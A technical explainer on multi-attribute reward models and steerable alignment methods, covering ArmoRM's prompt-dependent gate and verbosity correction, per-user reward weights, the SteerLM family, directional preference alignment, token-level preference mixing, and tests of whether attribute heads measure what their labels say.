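The scaling factor β starts at 100 and changes during training. It is needed because the combined scores of two answers usually differ by much less than 1. Without β, an answer that scores 0.03 higher would have a 51% predicted chance of being preferred, compared with 95% when β is 100.

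Suppose answer A scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, answer B scores 0.6 and 0.8, and B is labeled as the preferred answer. Training then shifts weight from helpfulness to safety on this prompt and on others with similar representations. But the loss depends only on how well the weights predict the label, so shifting weight to any other head on which B scores higher would also reduce it, even if the attribute that head is named after had nothing to do with why B was preferred.

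The labels come from ten preference datasets with about a million pairs in total. UltraFeedback supplies about a third of them, the Prometheus 2 preference collection a fifth and HH-RLHF about a sixth. The rest include questions and answers from Reddit, steps in mathematical solutions, code and a second safety dataset. The mix of datasets affects the gate's trade-offs, much as it does in a single-score model, and a large part of it is GPT-4's judgments. Training took less than ten minutes on one GPU, so another developer could easily retrain the gate on different preferences.

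A gate can help with one problem of pooled data. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that when some raters judge helpfulness and others harmlessness, a single-score model learns a ranking that depends on the size of each group. If the harmlessness raters mostly saw provocative prompts and the helpfulness raters mostly saw ordinary ones, the gate can learn different weights for the two kinds of prompt. But it can't separate the two groups if they judged the same kind of prompt, because it produces only one set of weights per prompt.

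### The hidden weight on verbosity

Most of the 19 scores rise with verbosity. Positive weights can't cancel this out, so the total would favour wordy answers. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from every other score before the gate's weights apply:

$$r'_i = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

They choose each λ_i so that the corrected score has no correlation with verbosity across the answers in UltraFeedback. With the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, this has a simple solution. The covariance of r′_i with verbosity must be zero, so

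$$\operatorname{Cov}(r_i, r_{\text{verbosity}}) - \lambda_i \operatorname{Var}(r_{\text{verbosity}}) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r_i, r_{\text{verbosity}})}{\operatorname{Var}(r_{\text{verbosity}})}$$

This is how many points attribute i tends to rise when verbosity rises by one point. The team used Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values and has no such formula, but the idea is the same. For the verbosity score itself, λ is 1, which removes the score completely, because any remaining multiple would still correlate perfectly with verbosity.

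Putting the corrected scores into the weighted sum shows how much verbosity really counts:

$$R = \sum_{i \neq v} g_i\,(r_i - \lambda_i r_v) = \sum_{i \neq v} g_i r_i \;-\; \Big(\sum_{i \neq v} g_i \lambda_i\Big)\, r_v$$

where v stands for verbosity. The effective weight on verbosity is −Σgᵢλᵢ over the other heads. It is negative whenever the λs are positive, even though the gate can't output a negative weight.

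The effect can reverse which of two answers scores higher. Suppose the gate assigns weights of 0.9 to helpfulness, 0.1 to safety and 0 to verbosity, and λ is 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety. Two new answers, A and B, are equally safe, but A is slightly more helpful and much wordier.

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Verbosity | Total before correction | Total after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
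| Answer A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.551 |
| Answer B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.609 |
| Gate's weight | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | | |
| Effective weight | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.37 | | |
| Contribution (A minus B) | +0.09 | 0 | −0.148 | | −0.058 |

After the correction, A's helpfulness is 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.52 and its safety is 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.83, which gives 0.9 × 0.52 + 0.1 × 0.83 = 0.551. The same steps give B 0.609. Verbosity decides the comparison even though its weight in the gate's output is zero.

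The released code matches this derivation. It stores the correction as a 19-by-19 matrix T, whose verbosity row holds −λ_i, and multiplies the gate's output by the transpose of T to get the effective weights. The entry for verbosity is then the sum of each gate weight times −λ_i. Wang and colleagues' sample code prints these effective weights instead of the raw ones, so anyone who follows it gets the right figures.

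For the prompt about synonyms, the three largest effective weights are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for UltraFeedback's instruction-following. The negative weight for verbosity confirms that the correction is having an effect. The weight for code complexity is odd, because the prompt has nothing to do with code. The code-complexity head may respond to something more general that also matters in a list of synonyms, or the gate may have learned a coincidence in its training pairs that reduced the loss, but the weight alone isn't enough to tell which. If the gate's weights sum to one, code complexity and instruction-following account for only 28% of the total, and the rest is spread over heads that the example doesn't print.

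The correction treats the whole correlation between verbosity and quality as bias, but a longer answer is sometimes better because it includes something the user needs. It also uses the same λ for a given head on every prompt. The penalty changes from prompt to prompt only because the gate shifts weight between heads, so a request for a detailed tutorial can carry the same penalty as a yes-or-no question. The penalty can therefore be too large on some prompts and too small on others, even if the correlation across all of UltraFeedback is zero.

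### How much does the gate improve accuracy?

ArmoRM led the RewardBench leaderboard when Wang and colleagues announced it in May 2024. That lead matters less now because newer models score close to the benchmark's maximum. The comparisons behind it are still useful because the conference version of the paper tests the gate against fixed weights, which the preprint did not.

| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Older datasets (half weight) |
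|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original single-score model (backbone) | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
| ArmoRM, learned fixed weights | 84.9 | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 75.3 |
| ArmoRM, gate | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| Nemotron-4 340B, HelpSteer2 | 89.3 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 | 67.4 |

The overall scores here include RewardBench's optional set of older preference datasets. ArmoRM's score is often given as 90.8, which excludes them. The original single-score model gets 84.7 without those datasets and 83.6 with them, so comparing 90.8 with 83.6 would exaggerate the gain. NVIDIA's much larger model leads ArmoRM by 0.3 points with the older datasets and by 1.2 without them.

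ArmoRM beats the model that supplied its backbone by 5.4 points. This gain combines the effects of the 19 heads, the gate, the verbosity correction and further training on rated and ranked answers. A version with the same heads and correction learns its weights in the same training setup but uses the same weights for every prompt. It beats the model that supplied the backbone by only 1.3 points, and the gate adds the other 4.1.

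This is good evidence that varying the weights by prompt helped on this benchmark. About four-fifths of the gate's gain comes from Chat-Hard, where accuracy rose by 14.5 points. Wang and colleagues used safety to explain why fixed weights are too rigid, but Safety accuracy rose by only 2.0 points. Chat got slightly worse. The Safety result gives their reasoning little support, but it doesn't refute it, because fixed weights already scored 90.2 on Safety.

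The comparison also can't show that the attribute names matter. The gate could combine any 19 sufficiently different linear heads, and it might have done as well with unnamed ones. To test this, one could keep the gate and replace the 19 rated attributes with directions learned from preferences alone. Another useful comparison would be a single-score model given more training on the same million pairs. Without these comparisons, the result is stronger evidence for prompt-dependent scoring than for attributes.

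A learned gate probably helps more when the prompts are varied, because it can add little if every prompt calls for roughly the same trade-off. In the test of entropy weights, where all the attributes were safety rules and all the tasks concerned safety, a learned gate beat equal weights by only half a point.

### Weights that ignore the answer

The gate sets the weights from the prompt alone, so it can give safety too little weight when a harmless prompt gets a dangerous answer. Suppose a user asks how to remove mould from a bathroom, and the gate sets the weights to 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.05 for safety. One answer recommends mixing bleach with vinegar, which releases chlorine gas, and scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety. A safe answer scores 0.8 and 1.0. If verbosity is ignored, the dangerous answer gets the higher total, 0.86 against 0.81. The safe answer would rank higher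 if the safety weight were above 0.1, but nothing in the prompt suggests that safety needs more weight.

Llama 2's rule handles this case better because it also depends on the answer. The dangerous answer's safety score is below the threshold of 0.15, so its reward would be 0.1, while the safe answer's would be 0.8. A developer could add a similar threshold to ArmoRM. The problem may be less common than the example suggests, since raters who noticed the danger would probably give the answer lower scores for helpfulness and correctness too.

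Giving the gate only the prompt, however, ensures that every answer to that prompt is scored with the same weights. If the weights also depended on the answer, a rude but accurate answer might be scored mostly on accuracy and a polite but wrong one mostly on politeness, and both could do well. A policy in training could also learn to include phrases that shift weight towards the attributes on which it already scores highly. In a long conversation, though, the prompt includes the model's earlier answers, so these can still affect the weights.

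Because the weights vary, the combined score also isn't comparable across prompts, even though regression makes the attribute scores comparable. A total of 0.6 might mostly reflect correctness on one prompt and code style on another, and the verbosity penalty differs too. A developer who wants to discard training examples below a certain quality would do better to set thresholds on the individual scores.

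Like fixed weights, the gate can't make the importance of verbosity depend on whether the answers are correct. Li (2025) models preferences with decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no questions, here about the five HelpSteer2 ratings. For example, a tree might use verbosity only when neither answer leads by more than a point on correctness. A person can read such a rule, and it can express priorities that no weighted sum can. Li's trees predict which answers various language models prefer, so they describe those models' values, not necessarily people's.

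### Weights for each user

ArmoRM gives everyone who sends the same prompt the same weights. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 fit weights to each user. One of them is LoRe, which *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes with the formula

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top}\, V\, w_u$$

Here e is a reward model's representation of the prompt and answer, each column of V acts as a head that all users share, and w_u holds the weights for user u. For a single prompt, ArmoRM has the same structure, with its 19 heads in place of V and the gate's output in place of w_u. But ArmoRM trains its heads on ratings of named attributes, while LoRe learns V and the users' weights together from preferences.

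This makes LoRe's weights harder to interpret. For any invertible matrix M,

$$V w_u = (V M)\,(M^{-1} w_u)$$

so a different set of heads with different weights gives exactly the same reward for every answer. Two developers could fit the same users equally well and publish different weights for them. Ratings prevent this in ArmoRM, because the correctness head has to predict correctness ratings whatever the weights are. That is a real advantage of named attributes, even if they don't improve accuracy.

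*Reward Basis Decomposition* addresses this difficulty by separating what users have in common from where they differ, then analysing each part. This distinction helps an outsider because the common part affects everyone, and personal weights may not change it.

Fitting weights to a user requires some of that user's choices, but people won't answer hundreds of questions. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) therefore chooses which pairs of answers to show based on how uncertain the weights still are. Suppose a model has two heads, for conciseness and formality, whose weights sum to one. In the first pair, one answer leads by 0.5 on conciseness and trails by 0.5 on formality. If the user picks it, the weight on conciseness is probably above 0.5. In a good second pair, one answer would lead by 0.25 on conciseness and trail by 0.75 on formality, since the user should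 pick it only if the weight is above 0.75. Each reliable choice halves the remaining range, though real choices are noisier.

In the paper's test with people, some participants preferred the personalized answer almost every time, while another group was close to indifferent. The baseline was GPT-4o, which the researchers couldn't fine-tune, so they had it revise its original answers to suit each user. The test therefore shows that the method can learn something useful about some users, but it didn't measure how well a policy would do after training on their weights.

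*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) argues that earlier methods estimate each user's weights in isolation and treat the result as exact, so weights based on three choices look as certain as weights based on three hundred. The paper's method uses patterns across users and tracks the uncertainty. Like ArmoRM's gate, it requires weights to be non-negative and sum to one. Because weights can't be negative, ArmoRM needed a separate verbosity correction, and here a user who dislikes formal answers needs a head that rewards informality.

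Setting weights for each user can capture disagreements between users that a gate based only on the prompt would average out. User weights suit matters of taste, such as conciseness and formality, better than safety. A user who always picks the most detailed answer to dangerous questions would end up with a low weight on safety, which may endanger people who had no part in those choices. Someone still has to decide which attributes users may adjust.

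### Weights that change during training, and gates that mix models

Other methods vary the weights during training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) adapts them using hypervolume, a measure of how much of the range of possible scores a set of policies covers. The objectives are accuracy, short answers and clarity. The paper compares adaptive with fixed weights in nine cases, combining three learning algorithms with three starting priorities. Adaptive weights gave higher accuracy in seven cases but improved all three objectives in only four. With one algorithm and a focus on accuracy, for example, accuracy rose from 0.827 to 0.829, but answer length rose from 677 to 813 and clarity fell.

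*SAW* (2026) changes the weights with the stage of training. In an experiment on tool use with a 1.5B model, it helped the policy learn the required output format sooner, but all the versions ended up at about the same level. The gains were larger on summarizing Reddit posts, where the rewards had not already levelled off. To check weights like these, an outsider needs their history as well as their final values, because a policy can keep habits it learned under earlier weights.

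*Evolutionary Soups* (2026) uses a gate to mix the parameters of expert language models instead of combining reward scores. The mix can be the same for every prompt, vary by prompt, or vary by both prompt and layer. The paper shows that mixing each layer separately can achieve combinations of rewards that a single mix for all layers can't. But with two experts and 32 layers, there are 32 proportions to inspect for each prompt instead of one, and none of them measures how much helpfulness counts against safety.

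In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), the user sets the weights by writing them into the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, the reward combines the attribute scores using the same weights, so a single policy covers many trade-offs without retraining. The user can read and change the weights, but what 80% means in practice depends on how the training scores are scaled and what each one measures.

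## How can attribute scores steer a language model directly?

Attribute conditioning trains a language model on the separate attribute scores instead of combining them into one number with weights or a gate. The developer includes the scores in the model's input during training, so the model learns what answers with those scores look like. Whoever runs the model later can then ask for the scores they want. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed this version of the idea at NVIDIA in *SteerLM*, as a simpler alternative to RLHF that also lets users adjust a model after training.

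### How SteerLM works

1. Train an attribute predictor. Dong and colleagues used 48,800 conversations from Open Assistant and kept seven of its 13 labels, including quality, toxicity and humor. They converted the ratings to a scale of 0 to 9 and trained a language model to write them out as text. NVIDIA later switched to a reward model with a regression head for each attribute, which worked better.
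2. Label a dialogue dataset. The predictor rates every answer in Open Assistant, and also the 348,600 conversations in HH-RLHF, which have no attribute ratings of their own. Using one predictor throughout also evens out differences between strict and lenient raters.
3. Fine-tune a language model on the answers, with each answer's scores placed before it.
4. At use, put the desired scores in the same place and let the model write the answer.

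The third step is ordinary fine-tuning with a longer input. If a stands for the scores, x for the prompt and y_t for the answer's token at position t, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid a, x, y_{<t})$$

In NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by SteerLM Method*, a tutorial, the example question asks for a poem about NVIDIA in the style of Shakespeare. After the question come a marker that opens the assistant's turn, a marker that opens the labels, and a line of nine scores. The line asks for 4 on quality and 0 on toxicity, humor and creativity, and ends with the five HelpSteer attributes:

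`helpfulness:4,correctness:4,coherence:4,complexity:4,verbosity:4`

The model then writes the poem. A user can request a shorter poem by changing the last number to 1. Researchers still use this format for comparison. *Steerable by Design* (2026) includes a SteerLM-style baseline, fine-tuned on 361,018 conversations with a similar list of labels and levels in the input.

Attribute scores let the model learn from bad answers without imitating them by default. Plain fine-tuning on a poor answer makes poor answers more likely. When a score precedes each answer in training, the model learns to associate poor answers with low scores, and the user can then ask for a high score. Dong and colleagues measured the effect on 80 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. A 43B model fine-tuned on Open Assistant without scores got 79.7% of ChatGPT-3.5's total, and adding the human ratings to the input raised this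 to 96.2%. Further changes to the data, including the use of the predictor's ratings, raised it to 103.7%.

An optional extra round of training added only another 0.5 points. The team asked the model for top-quality answers, had the predictor rate them, and trained the model on them again. They labelled each answer with the scores it received, not the scores they had requested, so the model wouldn't learn to give weak answers when asked for a 9.

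GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher, and SteerLM's answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT-3.5. Twelve volunteers who compared the answers without knowing which model wrote them also ranked SteerLM first, but the uncertainty ranges for the two models overlapped.

### The HelpSteer experiment

Later in 2023, Wang and colleagues on the HelpSteer team applied the method to Llama 2 70B. They trained their predictor on both HelpSteer and Open Assistant ratings and used it to label Open Assistant's answers. When prompting the model, they requested a score of 4 for quality and for each of the five HelpSteer attributes, and 0 for creativity, humor and toxicity.

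The main test was MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on which GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10. TruthfulQA measures how much probability a model assigns to true options on 817 questions. One baseline used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

| Model | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | Mean answer length (characters) |
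|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | 7.54 | 0.561 | 1,193 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 6.29 | 0.493 | 604 |
| RLHF on HH-RLHF | 7.21 | 0.504 | 832 |
| DPO on HH-RLHF | 6.94 | 0.502 | 788 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 6.86 | 0.528 | 1,351 |

Plain fine-tuning is the fairest comparison because it used the same prompts and answers and left out only the scores. Part of the 1.25-point gap may come from length, since SteerLM's answers were twice as long. Length can't explain everything, because Llama 2 Chat wrote even longer answers but scored lower, and human raters preferred SteerLM's answers over them 57.5% of the time. The comparison with RLHF is weaker evidence for the method because SteerLM learned from HelpSteer's ratings and the RLHF model learned from a different dataset. The RLHF model did need about five times as much computing power.

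The team also changed one requested score at a time. Raising verbosity lengthened the average answer from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising complexity moved the reading level only from grade 8.5 to grade 9.1 on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, but that scale is based on the length of sentences and words, so it probably misses some of the change. When someone asked what gravity is, the low-complexity answer described a pull that keeps planets in orbit, while the high-complexity answer mentioned the curvature of spacetime.

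The original SteerLM model's controls for toxicity and humor were uneven too. On 100 prompts chosen to provoke bad answers, moving the toxicity setting from 0 to 9 raised the average score from an automatic toxicity classifier only modestly, from 0.063 to 0.104. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 0.066. The humor setting had a more abrupt effect when someone asked for a joke. The model told one at a setting of 9, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any.

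### Does each score control its own attribute?

Wang and colleagues retrained the model several times, leaving out one HelpSteer attribute each time.

| Attribute left out | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | Mean answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.54 | 0.561 | 1,193 |
| Helpfulness | 7.17 | 0.575 | 1,086 |
| Correctness | 6.92 | 0.547 | 1,175 |
| Coherence | 7.13 | 0.538 | 1,170 |
| Complexity | 7.12 | 0.537 | 1,143 |
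| Verbosity | 7.07 | 0.522 | 1,022 |

Dropping helpfulness raised the TruthfulQA score from 0.561 to 0.575. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that training a model only to be helpful, as much RLHF does, can make it less correct. They may be right, but the increase is only 0.014, and with 817 questions, the standard error of a single score could be as high as 0.017.

They also conclude that the model uses each attribute effectively, because removing one worsens the corresponding measure. The verbosity result fits this, since answers were shortest without that attribute. The correctness result is less convincing. Removing correctness lowered the TruthfulQA score by 0.014, but removing coherence, complexity or verbosity lowered it by more. If the correctness score were the main thing keeping the model truthful, removing it should have caused the largest drop. The helpfulness score may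 have compensated, because the two sets of ratings overlap so much. Either way, a user who sets `correctness:4` can't assume that this setting is what makes the answer correct.

### SteerLM 2.0: training towards the requested scores

The original method never checks whether a new answer earns the scores the user requested. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues developed SteerLM 2.0 to add that check. It starts from Bayes' rule:

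$$P(y \mid a, x) = \frac{P(a \mid x, y)\,P(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} P(a \mid x, y')\,P(y' \mid x)} \;\propto\; P(a \mid x, y)\,P(y \mid x)$$

The two factors on the right can come from existing models. P(y|x) is the probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model would write answer y, and P(a|x,y) is the probability that the answer has scores a. An ideal steerable model would favour answers for which both probabilities are high.

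The reward model predicts a single value for each attribute, so the team first had to turn that value into probabilities. They rescaled each prediction to a value r between 0 and 1 and used a Beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities in that range, with parameters 24r and 24(1 − r). A prediction of 3 out of 4 becomes a curve centred on 3 with a standard deviation of about 0.35 points, so the answer has some chance of counting as a 4 but almost none of counting as a 1.

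Nobody can list every possible answer, so training relies on samples. The original SteerLM model, Q′, writes ten answers to a prompt, and each gets a weight:

$$w_i = \frac{P(a \mid x, y_i)\,P(y_i \mid x)}{Q'(y_i \mid a, x)}$$

The division corrects for the fact that Q′ writes some answers more often than the ideal model would. Training then compares each answer's share of the total weight with its share under the model in training, and moves the second towards the first. An invented case with three answers shows one step:

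| Answer | P(a\|x,y) | P(y\|x) ÷ Q′ | Weight | Target share | Current share | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.33 | more likely |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.33 | less likely |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.33 | less likely |

The current shares are equal because the new model starts as a copy of Q′. Answer 2 matches the requested scores fairly well, but training still makes it less likely because the ordinary model would write it only half as often as Q′ does. This factor discourages strange text that happens to score well. The risk seems real, since *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its version of the original SteerLM drifted far from the fine-tuned model it started from and produced text with very high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigned it very low probability. That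 version differs from NVIDIA's in several ways, so NVIDIA's model may not have had the same problem.

### SteerLM 2.0 against DPO and PPO

Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B with each method, using the HelpSteer2 reward model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. In two more tests, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena Hard, a language model compares each answer with a reference answer. AlpacaEval 2.0 also corrects for answer length.

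| Policy | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO, repeated | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

The MT Bench scores are not comparable with the 7.54 from 2023 because a different version of GPT-4 judged them. SteerLM 2.0 scored 0.11 points higher than SteerLM on MT Bench but did not improve on any of the other three tests. It beat plain fine-tuning only on MT Bench, where the scores are probably inflated because the team also used that test to choose which saved versions of the models to report.

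DPO came first on TruthfulQA and Arena Hard. PPO came first on AlpacaEval 2.0 but sharply lowered the TruthfulQA score. Wang and colleagues suggest that SteerLM 2.0 suits MT Bench because its questions contain several requirements at once, and comparing ten similar answers teaches the model which small differences matter. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

The table also doesn't show how closely answers match the requested scores, even though SteerLM 2.0 was meant to improve that match. The team trained it on a single set of requested scores, with 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 2 for complexity and verbosity. The results therefore show how good its answers were with that one setting, but not whether a user could steer it better than the original SteerLM.

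The gain from conditioning also depended on the training data. SteerLM raised the MT Bench score from 6.75 to 7.44 on Open Assistant, where quality varies widely, but only from 7.96 to 8.17 on the newer dataset used for the table, where most answers were already good. As training data improves, putting scores in the input becomes more useful for controlling responses than for improving their quality.

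### Asking for a direction instead of a score

A user can ask SteerLM for a combination of scores that no answer could have. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. A useful summary may not fit into so few words, and the model has no examples of one to follow, so its answer is hard to predict.

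Directional preference alignment replaces the target scores with a direction, which is a list of weights whose squares add up to one. The language model learns to give the answer with the highest weighted sum of attribute scores. Suppose a user chooses weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity. An answer with a helpfulness of 60 and a verbosity of 50 gets 48 − 30 = 18. A more helpful but much wordier answer, with 70 on both, scores lower, at 56 − 42 = 14. If the user cared only about helpfulness, they would choose weights of 1 and 0, and the second answer would score higher.

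Wang, Lin and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ArmoRM, trained Mistral-7B in repeated rounds:

1. For each prompt, pick five directions at random and have the model write 16 answers for each.
2. Score the answers for helpfulness and verbosity, and keep the one with the highest weighted sum for that direction.
3. Fine-tune the model on the answers kept, with the direction written into the input.

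The team used a SteerLM model for the first round, which needed a model that could already vary its answers on request. After four rounds, their model offered better combinations of helpfulness and verbosity than SteerLM or DPO, as scored by their own reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it still beat SteerLM but only roughly matched DPO. The team points out that fitting one reward model closely doesn't guarantee similar results from another judge.

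A direction can always be followed, because one of the available answers always has the highest total. Like any set of weights, though, it can't select some compromises. In the earlier example of a risky question, no direction with positive weights would pick the careful partial answer that scored 0.45 on both helpfulness and safety. Requesting target scores of 0.45 for both attributes would describe that answer exactly, but some target scores are impossible for any answer to meet.

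Rewards-in-context, another method from 2024, combines the two. It trains a model on inputs that contain reward scores, much as SteerLM does, but the user states how much each objective matters and the system converts these weights into target scores. If a user puts nearly all the weight on helpfulness, the system requests a very high helpfulness score and a lower safety score. The developer's conversion formula determines how much lower, so it too contains a value judgment.

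### Combining preferences one token at a time

Xie, Ban and colleagues point out in *UniARM* (2026) that writing preferences into the input still means fine-tuning the whole model, which is expensive. Other methods combine preferences later, when the model chooses each token.

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, gave one language model several output layers. They call these heads, but each one predicts the next token instead of scoring an attribute. In their method, MAH-DPO, each head learns from preference pairs for one objective using DPO, and all of them share a backbone. At use, the model adds up the heads' raw token scores z_i with weights w_i and turns the total into probabilities:

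$$P(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_i w_i z_i\Big)$$

Suppose the next word is either "Sure" or "Sorry". The helpfulness head scores them 2 and 0, and the harmlessness head scores them 0 and 3. With weights of 0.5 each, the totals are 1.0 and 1.5, so the model writes "Sorry" 62% of the time. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, the totals are 1.4 and 0.9, so it writes "Sure" 62% of the time. In tests on mathematics, human values and tutoring, Shen and colleagues report that changing the weights shifted behavior smoothly towards the chosen objective and kept other measures stable.

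UniARM leaves the main model unchanged and steers it with a second, often smaller, language model. That model is an autoregressive reward model, which means that it rewards each token as the answer is written. It multiplies the main model's probabilities by its own:

$$P(\text{next token}) \;\propto\; P_{\text{main}} \times \big(P_{\text{reward}}\big)^{1/\beta}$$

If the main model gives two tokens 60% and 40%, and the reward model gives them 20% and 80%, then with β = 1 the products are 0.12 and 0.32. Normalizing these raises the second token's probability from 40% to 73%. A larger β would weaken the reward model's effect.

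To let users set the trade-off, Xie and colleagues turn a short description of each objective into a list of numbers and average these lists using the user's weights. The averaged list scales and shifts the reward model's internal features, so one small model can serve every mix of preferences. On a safety task, they report an 18.5% gain in hypervolume, the measure of coverage mentioned earlier. They also report a 30.2% gain in how well the answers' rewards matched the requested weights. Their small reward models can guide much larger language models, such as a 7B reward model guiding a 65B main model.

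### Mixing policies instead of rewards

A third approach trains a separate policy for each reward and then combines the policies. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, which criticized weighted sums for their sensitivity to scale, argues for this approach. The policies can be combined by averaging their parameters, as "reward soups" do, or by combining their predictions. Both methods avoid retraining when the user's priorities change, but they require a full model for each reward. Xie and colleagues left both out of their comparisons with 13B and 65B models because training so many large models would have cost too much.

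Mixing policies doesn't always escape the assumptions of a weighted sum. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal policy for reward r_i is

$$\pi_i(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_i(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a developer combines these policies by raising each one's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiplying, with weights that add up to one. The result is

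$$\prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)/\beta}$$

Ideally, this is the same policy that training on the weighted sum of the rewards would produce, so the developer avoids a training run but accepts the same trade-offs, including the same sensitivity to scale. The match is inexact in practice because real policies only approximate the ideal, and mixing one token at a time gives a somewhat different result from mixing whole answers.

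### Who chooses the scores?

SteerLM needs a number for every attribute, so most users will get whatever defaults the developer sets. Wang and colleagues set both verbosity and complexity to 4 for the first HelpSteer model and to 2 for HelpSteer2, because the lower setting gave better answers. Answers in the second dataset were longer, and raters gave them an average verbosity of 2.0, up from 1.5 in the first. The same number can correspond to quite different lengths in the two versions, so readers who see `verbosity:2` in a published configuration need to know which ratings the model learned from.

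The developer also decides which attributes users can change. Dong and colleagues left out Open Assistant's label for hate speech because they always wanted it off, but they kept toxicity and violence. They argue that these are useful for creating hostile characters in games and testing other systems for weaknesses. They acknowledge that malicious users could exploit these controls, and suggest giving users only some of them unless they can show an acceptable purpose. Hiding a control limits what users can request, but the model has still learned to respond to it.

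Wang, Lin and colleagues limited the choice more subtly, by training only on directions ranging from pure helpfulness to an equal mix of helpfulness and brevity. They never rewarded verbosity, since more helpful answers tend to be longer anyway. That suits most users, but there is no setting for someone who wants a long answer for its own sake.

Some combinations of scores may not work, even if the user can set every attribute. Helpfulness and correctness ratings are nearly the same in HelpSteer2, so a model trained on them sees few answers that score high on one and low on the other, and it has to extrapolate when a user asks for that combination. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) presents a method meant to help models handle shifts in preferences better at inference time, without changing their parameters.

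Target scores also don't specify how to trade one attribute against another, as weights do. When a request asks for 4 on both helpfulness and correctness but an answer can't achieve both, which one drops depends on patterns in the model's training data. With no weight to look up, an outsider would have to write prompts on which the two conflict, ask for 4 on both, and see which one falls short.

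## Does each head measure what its label says?

A user who sets `correctness:4` can't be sure that the setting controls correctness, and a head that scores answers may not measure what its label says either. If the correctness head mostly responds to length or tone, a published weight of 0.8 on correctness is a poor guide to how much correctness affects the combined score. Three tests can check a head against its label.

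| Test | Procedure | A correctness head passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Compare the head's scores on new answers with human ratings of the same attribute | the scores follow the correctness ratings |
| Isolation | Change another quality of an answer, such as its length, and leave its facts alone | the score stays the same |
| Cause | Change only the facts, for example by correcting an error | the score moves in the right direction |

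Agreement is the easiest to test because the ratings already exist. Regression also trains a head to match those ratings. The isolation and causal tests need someone to write pairs of answers that differ in a single quality.

### Why agreement is not enough

Suppose a "correctness" head trained on HelpSteer2 learned to output the helpfulness rating exactly. Its scores would correlate with the correctness ratings at 0.943, the correlation between the two sets of ratings, even though it had learned nothing specific to correctness. The head would fail the isolation test, because its score would rise if a rewrite made an answer more helpful without changing its accuracy.

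Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, study this problem in language models that act as judges. In one of their examples, a judge has to score a news summary for relevance, but its written reasoning complains that the summary is disjointed, which is a fault in coherence. Their measure, CorrGap, detects such leaks in three steps:

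1. For each text, compare the human rating of the target attribute with the average of its other ratings, using percentiles so that different scales don't matter.
2. Among texts with the same human rating on the target attribute, put the half with the larger differences in one group and the rest in another.
3. Calculate how well the judge's scores correlate with the human ratings in each group, and take the gap between the two correlations.

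If other attributes influence the judge, its scores will be less accurate on texts whose ratings on those attributes differ from their rating on the target attribute. The second step gives both groups a similar spread of ratings on the target attribute, so that their correlations are comparable.

To test the measure, Li and Chaturvedi applied it to FactScore, which splits a summary into small claims and checks each one against the source. Coherence and fluency should hardly affect this method. FactScore's gaps were between 5.0 and 5.9 with three different language models, and none was statistically significant. A general-purpose judge scoring the same attribute had significant gaps of 12.0 to 22.4.

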